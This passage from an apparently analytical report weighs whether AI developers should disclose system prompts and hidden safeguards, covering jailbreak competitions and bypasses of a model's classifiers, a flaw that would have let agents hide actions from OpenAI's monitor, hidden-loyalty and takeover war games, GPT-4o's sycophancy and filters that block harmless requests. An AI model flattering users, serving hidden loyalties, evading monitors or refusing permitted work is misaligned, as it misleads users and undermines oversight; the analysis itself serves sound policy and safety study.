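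*Position is Power* uses another standard, that a description should not vary with its audience. This standard detects flattery, because a model that tells nationalists and socialists what each wants to hear will have a wide spread. But a model that gave every user the same one-sided answer about abortion would get the best possible score, a spread of zero.

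## The case for publication and the reasons for secrecy

No test can settle which answers are fair, but developers could publish their choices and let other people judge them. OpenAI accepts this in principle, saying in its Model Spec that people should be able to see the important rules behind its models' behaviour and the reasons for them. Four arguments support publication, and they call for somewhat different disclosures.

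### Knowing how far to trust an answer

People who rely on a model's advice have an interest in knowing its aims:

1. How much weight advice deserves depends partly on what the adviser is trying to achieve.
2. A developer can give a model aims that users can't infer from its answers.
3. So users need to know those aims in order to decide how much weight the answers deserve.

In Anthropic's experiment with statisticians, nothing in the agent's arguments showed that its side had been decided by a coin flip. The AI Futures Project imagines a sad user who asks ChatGPT for reassurance, and ChatGPT suggests a particular brand of antidepressant. The drug might suit her, but she would treat the suggestion differently if she knew the manufacturer had paid for it.

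One objection is that people who see a model's instructions may still not understand their effect. In an experiment described in *Neural Transparency* (Karny and colleagues, 2025), 80 Americans each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot. Before using it, they rated from 0 to 10 how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and honesty. The team compared these ratings with scores calculated as a weighted sum of the model's activations, as in a probe. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy. They had written the prompts themselves, so people reading a company's prompt would probably do no better.

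The scores are also predictions, and the team did not check them against the participants' conversations. A rating of 7 out of 10 also may not be equivalent to 70% of the highest score the team could produce. Participants predicted relative levels of empathy better than absolute ones. Those who expected more empathy generally had prompts with higher empathy scores (a correlation of 0.68).

This objection doesn't defeat the argument for publishing the model's aims, because aims are easier to understand than the effects of a long prompt. A user can see why a paid recommendation deserves suspicion without being able to predict the chatbot's tone. A model may depart from its stated aims, but Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that openness about intentions is important regardless. A user who knows the intention can at least recognise when the model departs from it.

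### Accountability and concentrated power

The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* is mainly about who controls AI. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A few companies' models will shape what many people believe, and may eventually control much of the economy.
2. The head of such a company could secretly instruct its models to serve his own interests.
3. Outsiders can object to such instructions only if they can see them.
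4. So companies should publish their prompts and behaviour specifications.

The group's near-term worry is a version of Grok that guides people on X towards favourable opinions of Elon Musk in ways that are hard to identify. It compares this with Google's past influence over which ideas people could easily find. Besides making ideas harder to find, a chatbot can persuade its users to abandon them.

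The longer-term fear is of a hidden loyalty in a far more capable system. The group runs war games about such systems, and many of the games reach a crisis in which rival factions fight for control. In some, the government tries to seize the AI companies, which respond by trying to overthrow it. The outcome sometimes depends on a detail of the specification. A developer might tell its model to obey the chief executive even against its usual ethical rules, or to follow company decisions only if they are legal, ethical and made through normal procedures. If the specification is public, people have a chance to object to the dangerous version before anyone can use it.

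A company planning such an abuse could publish a harmless specification and train its model on a different one, or follow the published one only in the models it sells. A reader commenting on the blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* called a public specification "cold comfort" if the company's internal models follow one that puts shareholders or the company first.

The AI Futures Project replies that companies usually avoid explicit lies because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish lies more harshly than silence. This is the best reason to want a published specification. A company that has published nothing can change its model's loyalties without contradicting itself, but once it has published a specification, a secret change is a deception that an employee can specifically report.

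The protection is limited to what the statement covers, though. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't mention products that other businesses build on its models, or models that only its staff use. An employee who found a slanted prompt in an internal research tool could not show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

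The group also considers a chief executive who gains control of a superintelligence and then rewrites its specification. The group hopes that a well-aligned system would refuse to comply, but this assumes that the earlier training worked and that nobody had already planted a loyalty in it. Publication offers more protection while outsiders can still act on what they read.

### Research on a system that changes

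Researchers have a narrower interest in disclosure:

1. Other people can check a finding about a model only if they know which version it concerns.
2. Developers often change a model without changing its name.
3. So developers should keep a public record of the changes.

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, each with new post-training. In a paper, the name "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" alone could refer to the original or to any of these updates. Suppose one team found in March 2025 that the model endorsed 40% of bad business plans, and another found on April 26 that it endorsed 70%. The likelier cause of the difference would have been the sycophantic update, which OpenAI began to withdraw two days later, but the second team might have suspected a mistake in the first team's method.

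Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by using the API, where developers offer dated versions of their models. But a dated version keeps only the weights constant. The app adds a system prompt, filters and memory, so anyone who wants to know how ChatGPT treats distressed teenagers has to test the app itself. Chauvin and colleagues found that API services can also change without notice.

A record of changes can show which results are comparable, though it can't bring back a withdrawn model. Neumann and colleagues propose that companies treat system prompts as versioned documents and record what changed, when, why and on whose authority, along with the expected effects and a plan for reversing the change. Most of this would be more useful to an auditor than to a researcher, who often needs only the date and some proof that two versions differ. The hashes that Camargo suggests would provide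 that proof without revealing the text, so the need to compare results is the weakest argument for publishing the content of an intervention.

### Disputing a rule

People may also want to challenge a rule that affects them:

1. People should be able to dispute the rules that a company applies to them.
2. They can't dispute a rule that they don't know about.
3. So the company should tell them what the rules are.

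One participant in the survey by Neumann and colleagues said they were curious about the system prompt behind a refusal because AI sometimes ignores or refuses innocent requests. A user who can't see the rule can complain only about the answer, which the company can treat as an isolated mistake. But if a music critic knows that Anthropic forbids Claude to quote even one verse, she can argue that the rule is stricter than copyright law requires.

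However, knowing a rule does not give someone the power to change it. Lawfare says it is unclear whether outside readers will have any real authority to amend Claude's constitution. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, but only a group inside the company can approve one.

Publicity can still change a company's policy when the public has no formal power over it. OpenAI says it has made many changes to the Model Spec because of public feedback. The reversal over Claude Fable 5 is better evidence, because outsiders could watch it happen. Critics quoted the policy from the system card, and within about two days Anthropic replaced the silent safeguard with one that notifies users, though it kept the restriction on AI research. OpenAI also says that publishing its rules constrains the company itself, since it has to make any change explicit.

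### Why developers keep interventions secret

Developers often say that disclosure would help attackers. They also have other reasons for secrecy, some of which outsiders can only infer.

OpenEvidence, whose AI assistant answers medical questions for clinicians, makes the clearest claim that a prompt has commercial value. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), the company sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025, accusing it of trying to obtain OpenEvidence's system prompt, and sued Doximity and Veracity-Health in June. Its complaint against Pathway described the information as proprietary and a trade secret. Bloomberg Law also quotes OpenEvidence calling system prompts the "most critical information" behind the platform's value.

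No court tested that claim. *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the defendants in the Doximity case argued that the prompt was not secret because anyone could ask the assistant for it. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims and continued with one for breach of contract. A company suing its competitors also has a strong incentive to describe what it says they took as highly valuable.

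The claim is more plausible for a small company that builds on an existing model, and may have little else to protect, than for the model's developer. Anthropic has published its core prompts since 2024 and remains one of the leading developers. Openness may have helped it commercially. When the company began publishing the prompts, Alastair Paterson of the data protection firm Harmonic Security said in ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* that it seemed to be presenting itself as more open than OpenAI and Google.

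Developers also fear that rivals will copy their methods. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition, along with safety, as a reason for giving no details of how it trained the model. Secrecy protects training data and reward weights fairly well, because they are expensive to develop and hard to work out from a model's answers. Secrecy does less to protect behaviour that anyone can observe. In another of its lawsuits, OpenEvidence accused the defendants of using its assistant's answers to build an imitation, which wouldn't have required the prompt.

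Companies may keep instructions secret to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, but they rarely admit this, so these motives have to be inferred. Meta removed its hidden WhatsApp instructions after WIRED asked about them, which is consistent with embarrassment, although Meta said the text had never been meant for users. These motives deserve little weight as reasons for secrecy, because a rule that a company would be ashamed to publish is often one that users should see. But publication could make honest rules worse. If people on both sides of the abortion debate attack every precise instruction, a developer may switch to vague ones that nobody can criticise or test.

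One reason OpenAI gives for leaving out details is that they can change quickly. It keeps training recipes, for example, out of the Model Spec because they may change even when the intended behaviour doesn't. That makes sense for a document about intended behaviour, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't keep a separate log. OpenAI also didn't announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected, very wrongly, that the change would be subtle.

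OpenAI also points to complexity, saying that nobody can keep all of a model's behaviours, its training process and the consequences in their head. According to The Decoder, the company attributed the lack of detail in its release notes to a shortage of research methods for tracking and communicating subtle improvements, and called model updates an "artisanal, multi-person effort". Complexity is a good excuse for failing to predict an update's effects, but OpenAI could still say when it made the update and what the update was meant to achieve.

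The last reason for secrecy is that users may game a rule once they know it. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it said it had hidden Fable 5's safeguard because people can probe visible ones. It was concerned about people trying to get round a restriction on dangerous work, but the problem also arises in harmless settings. If a tutoring chatbot reveals the answer after three wrong attempts, a student who knows this can type three random numbers. The company could tell students that the tutor holds back answers to make them think, without telling them how many attempts it requires.

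### Whether anyone reads disclosures

The survey by Neumann and colleagues seems to be evidence against the objection that publication is pointless because hardly anyone will read a 25,000-word prompt or a 319-page system card. A sceptic could accept all four arguments and still raise this objection, so the survey's design matters.

The team collected 1,309 system prompts. Companies and a US government department had published 32 of them, and the rest came from popular online collections. They sorted the contents into seven topics, such as the model's role, style, values, and safety and compliance. They then explained system prompts to the survey's participants, all of whom had used conversational AI, and showed each person real examples from three of the topics. Participants also saw mock-ups of a chat window at eight moments, from first use to a system update, and chose when they would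 like information and in what form.

Only 12% of participants had been unaware that such instructions existed, while 43% knew about them and 45% had suspected it. On average, participants ticked 5.1 of ten possible reasons for wanting to see a prompt and 1.6 of ten reasons for not wanting to. More than half saw no personal reason against it, though about 73% accepted that publication carries security risks and 57% that it could lead to misuse. Far fewer worried about companies' legal liability or brands. When they could choose topics, they most often picked compliance and the quality of answers, and showed little interest in technical details of deployment.

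These answers don't refute the sceptic. The participants were paid and had just read an explanation of why prompts matter. Ticking a box also takes less effort than reading a prompt. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, not behaviour. They also cite research showing that most people never change a system's default settings, which suggests few would open a page of instructions hidden in a menu.

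Tens of thousands of people have shown some interest in prompts, though the sceptic is right about the typical user. In July 2025, the most popular collection that the team used had about 65,900 stars, which are roughly GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring, or some 7,600 for every star. Many of the people who starred the collection were probably programmers looking for prompts to imitate.

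### Summaries and partial disclosure

Shorter disclosures might reach more people. Neumann and colleagues suggest "prompt cards", based on model cards, with a brief summary for users and the full details in the settings. In their sample summary, users would read that the prompt guides the model to prioritise safety, for instance by flagging harmful content, and accuracy, by citing recent, verified sources.

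Almost any company could publish that sentence. Meta could truthfully have said that WhatsApp's chatbot aimed to give accurate advice and send people to official support, without mentioning the ban on recommending regulators. A useful summary would have to start with the rules users are least likely to expect, and companies have little incentive to choose those.

HassanNejad built a prototype called ReaLLM that lets users open the complete system prompt and shows, in a side panel, which parts may be influencing the current response. This could spare them from searching thousands of words for one relevant rule. But a second language model produces the explanation, which may be wrong and requires extra computing. HassanNejad presents the prototype as a demonstration and did not test whether it helps users.

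He warns that partial disclosure could be worse than none, and false confidence is a plausible reason. Suppose a hidden rule distorts 10 of every 100 answers. A user who checks half of all answers against other sources will catch about five of the distorted ones. If a reassuring extract from the prompt leads her to check only a fifth, she will catch about two, so the extract has left her worse off even if every word of it is true. If it had named the subject of the hidden rule, she could have checked just the answers on that subject.

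The evidence for this effect is mixed. HassanNejad cites one experiment in which people relied too heavily on a model because they could see how it worked, and another in which explanations reduced overreliance on difficult tasks by making answers easier to check. In the study by Karny and colleagues, 42 of the 80 participants saw a chart of their chatbot's predicted traits before using it. They rated the chart 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, but it made them no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They also revised their prompts about as often as the others.

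Participants who saw the chart reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1 for the group without it. This is weak evidence of false confidence, because the p-value was 0.042 and the team made ten such comparisons. If the chart had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result below 0.05. The increase in trust from before the chat to after it also did not differ significantly between the groups.

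### Whether expert readers are enough

Most people won't read system prompts or system cards, but they can still benefit from their publication, just as they benefit from company accounts that analysts and journalists read. Prompts and system cards already have readers like these. Willison had written about the change to ChatGPT's system prompt before OpenAI published its full explanation of the sycophancy episode. The silent safeguard described in Fable 5's system card became a public controversy within a day.

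Experts can also push a company to disclose more. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025. The text was not in the system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used it in training. In January 2026 Anthropic released the full constitution, which is more than ten times as long as the published system prompt for Opus 4.5.

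Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that outside experts can find mistakes that even well-meaning companies miss, and suggests that they might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's own testers sensed that something was wrong, but the company launched anyway. Outside experts are therefore useful partly because they can publish a warning even if the company disagrees with it.

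But experts mostly watch famous products. Anyone could have read Meta's instructions to the WhatsApp chatbot in the source code of its help pages, yet they became known only after a company scanned those pages. Volunteers are even less likely to examine the chatbot of a regional bank or a landlord, although its rules may matter more to the people who depend on it. Experts also can't see what happened in someone else's conversation. They could warn an engineer that a developer weakens some answers in her field, but only the developer could tell her that it had weakened the answer she was about to use.

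## Whether disclosure helps attackers, and how it can be limited

A developer that tells an honest engineer when it has weakened her answer has to give the same notice to someone trying to get round the safeguard, since it can't reliably tell the two apart. This was Anthropic's main reason, in June 2026, for hiding its safeguard on AI research. In full, the argument runs:

1. A safeguard that gives notice whenever it acts shows an attacker which of his requests it catches.
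2. He can use those results to reword a request until it gets through.
3. To catch the reworded requests too, the developer must flag a wider range of requests, many of them harmless.
4. A hidden safeguard gives him no such results, so it can be narrower.
5. Hiding the safeguard therefore spares harmless users.

The argument applies only to notifying users while they are using the model. Anthropic had already named the restricted subject and its general methods in the system card, so it evidently didn't think publishing those would defeat the safeguard. The argument also doesn't cover rules that don't restrict anything dangerous. Knowing that WhatsApp's chatbot must not mention regulators, or that a model favours one brand, doesn't help anyone carry out an attack.

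### What a wider filter costs

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is of the kind a developer wants to stop, and its classifier catches 95% of them. In a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 targets. If it also flags 0.02% of harmless requests, that adds about 200 false alarms, so 95 of 295 flags (32%) are correct. If giving notice forces the developer to widen the filter until it flags 0.2% of harmless requests, false alarms rise to about 2,000, and only 95 of 2,095 flags (4.5%) are correct. The error rates are invented, but the narrow filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, the share Anthropic expected for its silent safeguard.

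However, the two kinds of false alarm don't do equal harm. The hidden filter secretly weakens the answers 200 people get, while 2,000 people learn from the visible one that a weaker model has answered. If each of those 2,000 needs five minutes to work around that, they lose 10,000 minutes in total. The hidden filter wastes as much time if each user loses 50 minutes to a weakened answer, and finding a planted inefficiency in a training program could easily take days. The hidden filter looks better if the weaker model can't do the work at all, because 2,000 people then lose a whole task with the visible filter, compared with 200 with the hidden one.

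Hiding a safeguard deprives attackers of feedback only if they can't judge the answer themselves. Someone who asks for code to break into a computer can run it to see whether it works. They may miss a subtle weakening, but they still have a working program that is slightly worse. Hiding a safeguard should help most where answers are slow to check, as with advice on a laboratory experiment that takes months, yet Anthropic chose a visible fallback for biology.

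The companies Anthropic was most worried about were also the best equipped to detect a silent safeguard. A test that could reveal a 10-point drop in success rate would cost about $1,160, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models but not for a graduate student.

A developer can make probing harder without hiding anything, because every attempt passes through its own servers. For example, it could suspend an account for review after ten flags in a day. Someone who sends 20 ordinary requests a day, each with a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, would be flagged about once every 25 days. An attacker who expected 1,000 flags before succeeding would need 100 days or 100 accounts. Biologists and security researchers would reach the limit more often than ordinary users, so they would need a way to prove who they are.

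Anthropic's experience supports the claim that cautious filters catch many harmless requests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in a reply to a critic, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a filter that misses very few dangerous biology requests will wrongly block a significant number of harmless ones. He says that biologists joke about the filters and competitors advertise their looser ones. But a visible filter can be narrowed, since Anthropic greatly reduced its biology fallbacks by retraining the classifier, without hiding the safeguard. Anthropic's claim that a hidden safeguard could be ready sooner is therefore the more convincing part of its explanation.

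### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have debated secret designs for much longer. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on keeping its design secret from the enemy. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, has to stay secret. Modern ciphers follow this principle. Anyone can read the design of AES, a widely used standard, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion of them a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

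Applied to AI, the principle means that developers should build safeguards that still work when attackers know their design. This is sensible because system prompts often leak, and a leak would defeat any safeguard that depends on secrecy.

But a classifier has nothing equivalent to a key. A wrong key produces gibberish even if it differs from the right one by a single bit, so an attacker learns almost nothing from a failed guess. A classifier tends to give similar requests similar scores, so an attacker can use a failed attempt to decide what to try next. The developer can keep the classifier's weights secret, but they are not random like a key, so someone might get a useful imitation by training another classifier on similar examples.

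A cipher also has a more precise definition of success than a security filter. A cipher has to protect every message from everyone without the key, while a filter has to separate attack from defence. A request to find the flaws in a program may come from an attacker or from the program's owner, so the filter will make mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

An attacker on a hosted model has to send each attempt to the developer, which can close the attacker's account or retrain the classifier. This gives the developer an advantage over the cryptographer, because someone who has copied an encrypted message can work on it privately for years. The developer loses this advantage if it releases the weights, because people can then run the model on their own machines without the classifier.

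Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design. A developer could build a safeguard that would still work if its design were published, and withhold some details anyway to slow attackers down. The developer would then have to accept that publishing those details would do only limited harm.

### How announced safeguards have held up

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards provide some evidence on whether disclosure helps attackers, because Anthropic announced them, outlined their two-stage design in the system card and notifies users when they activate.

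Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan offered rewards to people who could get past the safeguards. By June 5, 2026, the public competition had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Two succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks, which also had legitimate uses. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks at once. However, participants were attacking Claude Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's classifier and a similar probe, rather than Fable 5 itself. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

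The conditions favoured the defence. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. At a rate of two successes in 100,000 attempts, a program that made one attempt a second would succeed about once every 14 hours on average, if its attempts were as good as a person's and nobody stopped it. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back after a block, completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with those models' usual safeguards.

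The UK AI Security Institute got further against the final launch version. Within a few hours, its testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. The institute was still testing at launch, and it warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

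Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The classifiers fell well short of that for single answers but did better on long tasks, which Anthropic considers the main route to widespread abuse. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. These results suggest that an attacker's skill matters much more than knowing that a safeguard exists.

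A public claim of a bypass can also be hard to interpret. Days after the launch, a researcher posted examples of what he said was a bypass. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

A report from Amazon had greater consequences. Its researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

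Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers very little, yet the model was off the market for 19 days because of it. A company facing such consequences has a reason to make its filters broad, even when a particular bypass poses little danger.

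Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company already used what it calls a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests it knows are probably harmless, and had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In *Fable is Back*, the newsletter writer Alberto called the extra false alarms "the one clearly backward move" and wondered whether users would in effect be limited to what Opus 4.8 can do.

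It is unclear whether visible notices contributed to any of this. Anthropic doesn't say that they helped Amazon's researchers, and a hidden classifier with the same gap would have needed the same repair. A developer could measure how much hiding the notices slows attackers by giving two groups of testers the same classifier and showing the notices to only one group. The results for Fable 5 are evidence that an announced safeguard can withstand a good deal of skilled attack, but without that comparison they don't show how much longer a hidden one would last.

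### Telling users without helping attackers

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a framework for rating jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. A developer could apply the same criteria to a disclosure by asking whether a given detail would make any jailbreak more powerful, broader, easier to use or easier to find. Many details would do none of these things, and the developer could limit who receives the rest or when they receive them.

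| Form of disclosure | Recipient | What it reveals | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules without detection details | Public | The restricted subjects, with examples | Little, since he knows his own subject |
| Notice with a reason category | Affected user | That a safeguard acted, and which kind | A result for each attempt |
| Delayed release | Public or affected user | Old rules, repaired flaws or past interventions | Mostly outdated information |
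| Redacted document | Public | Everything except the removed passages | Perhaps hints from what is missing |
| Auditor access | Chosen outsiders | Up to everything | Nothing, unless an auditor leaks it |
| Hash of a prompt | Public | A fingerprint of a text, for checking later | Nothing, if the developer adds a random number |

A developer that publishes its rules can safely withhold the threshold at which its classifier acts. But knowing that the classifier blocks requests scoring above 0.1, for example, helps an attacker only if he can work out his own request's score, which requires the classifier or a good imitation. The classifier's weights and training examples therefore need more protection than the threshold.

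Some error rates are also safer to publish than others. If a developer published how often its classifier blocks harmless chemistry questions, chemists could decide whether to rely on the model. But a list of the subjects in which the classifier most often misses dangerous requests would show attackers its weak points, so only auditors should see it.

A notice with a reason category gives an attacker little more than a bare notice does. With four categories, each request has five possible outcomes, including no flag, so the result carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a plain yes or no. Most of that extra information is useless to someone who already knows he asked about a dangerous virus. It is more useful to a home brewer whose question about yeast is labeled "bio", because she can tell that the filter misclassified it and report the error. Highlighting the exact words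 that triggered the flag would help her more, but it would also help the attacker.

Delayed disclosure is already normal for security flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for them, usually gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an AI example. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The nonprofits published a summary on October 22. OpenAI told them it had repaired the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

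A developer could also delay notice, for example by telling users each evening which of that day's answers it had weakened. An engineer would then lose at most a day's work. An attacker would have to wait until evening to learn which answers had been weakened, but he could send hundreds of variations during the day, so the delay would slow him less than it might seem.

### What a published hash proves

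A developer can keep its system prompt secret and still commit itself to the text by publishing a hash of it. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a text of any length into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a long, hard-to-guess text from its hash.

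Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its prompt on March 1, and in June a newspaper accuses it of telling its model that spring to favour a political candidate. The developer can show the prompt to an auditor, who computes its hash and compares it with the published one. If they match, this exact text existed by March 1 and wasn't rewritten in response to the accusation.

If people can guess most of a text, a plain hash of it can give away the rest. For example, an attacker who knows the whole prompt except for a limit somewhere between 1 and 100 can hash all 100 versions and see which one matches the published hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and later revealing the number only to those who need to check the hash. But this also prevents a legitimate use of plain hashes. With a plain hash of Claude's full prompt, anyone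 who had extracted the text could confirm that it was genuine, as long as their copy matched the original exactly.

A matching hash does not prove that the model received the prompt. The developer could have published the hash of a harmless prompt and given the model a different one, or added undeclared text to the declared prompt. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on text that included a line missing from its published files. A hash of those files would have matched them without revealing the missing line.

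Someone has to examine the running system to establish what the model received. An auditor with access to the servers could compute the hash there. Some processors can also sign a statement of which software they have loaded, and a user's app could check that signature before accepting an answer. But part of the input changes with every request, including the date, remembered facts about the user and any inserted reminders. A hash could therefore cover the fixed text and the rules for adding to it, and an auditor could sample real requests to check whether they follow those rules.

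### What auditors can add

METR's work on Anthropic is a good test of auditor access. The public, redacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, with a part on important limitations. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes used the internal version. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

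Readers of the public report alone would have overestimated the monitoring. The reviewers told the public about the weakness but withheld the examples, which attackers could have exploited. Access to secret material doesn't always make an auditor more critical. In February, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on an unredacted version, had found that the evidence was generally represented clearly.

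The October review also had two weaknesses. Jurkovic and her colleagues relied solely on a document written by Anthropic, so they could learn only about problems the company had recorded in it. Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. That power makes any favourable review less informative, because the public would never see the reviews a company had blocked.

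For its next assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

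METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which is a lot. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An auditor's word is a reasonable substitute for evidence that any competent person would read the same way, such as whether a prompt contains a certain sentence, but less so for evidence that experts might interpret differently.

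METR disagreed with Anthropic in public despite the secrecy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

The terms of the OpenAI exercise were stricter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what the company had redacted. Their staff worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. These precautions directly address AI companies' worry that evaluators could take what they learn to rivals. The ban on disclosing redactions does much less to protect trade secrets, because an evaluator can say that a passage is missing, and whether it matters, without revealing what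 it contained.

An auditor may need only one sentence to reassure readers about withheld text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A developer that publishes part of its system prompt could ask an auditor for a similar statement, for instance that nothing in the unpublished tool and memory instructions contradicts the published text. Readers would then have less reason to fear that the extract was misleading, without the developer having to reveal the rest.

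Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture. Their job is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic would probably need auditors with a different job, like the system prompt reviewers that *AISPA* proposes, to find out whether Claude's unpublished instructions are fair to shoppers, patients or voters.

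## What the law requires

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. As of December 2026, none of the main American or European laws on AI requires developers to publish their system prompts or tell users when an intervention has changed an answer. Several require narrower disclosures to consumers, government buyers, business customers or regulators.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The broadest American rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which long predates chatbots. It bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision.

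The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the agency proposed on July 1, applies this test to hidden steering. Its argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue their own objective, and they rely on it. The FTC cites a finding that they accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
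3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other objective, without saying so, defeats that expectation.
4. The hidden objective is material, because it bears on whether people use the system and believe it.
5. So the company is probably deceiving its customers, whatever its motive.

The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort facts in order to correct "historical injustices". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists other motives the agency has in mind, including public pressure and avoiding liability under state law. The FTC's theory depends on the developer's aim, so it could apply equally to fine-tuning, a system prompt or a steering vector.

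Ordinary errors fall outside the theory. A company does not deceive anyone just because its model invents a court case due to technical limits, though Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that misstating how often such errors occur might be deceptive. The FTC also exempts refusals to produce content that the US Constitution does not protect, such as child sexual abuse material, and limits meant to prevent cyberattacks.

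A company may pursue other objectives if it tells people clearly enough. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that later disappears into fine print probably wouldn't be either. The more the steering departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. Anthropic's original disclosure of its silent safeguard, which appeared only in Fable 5's system card, would have had trouble meeting that standard. The FTC doesn't require a notice with each affected answer, so a permanent line beside the chat box might be enough, even if users could not tell which answers it applied to.

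The statement would not be binding even in final form, since it only explains how the agency reads an existing law. It appears to be unfinished. Comments closed on July 31, and *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, by the lawyer DiResta, still called it a proposed statement in late September.

### The clash with Colorado

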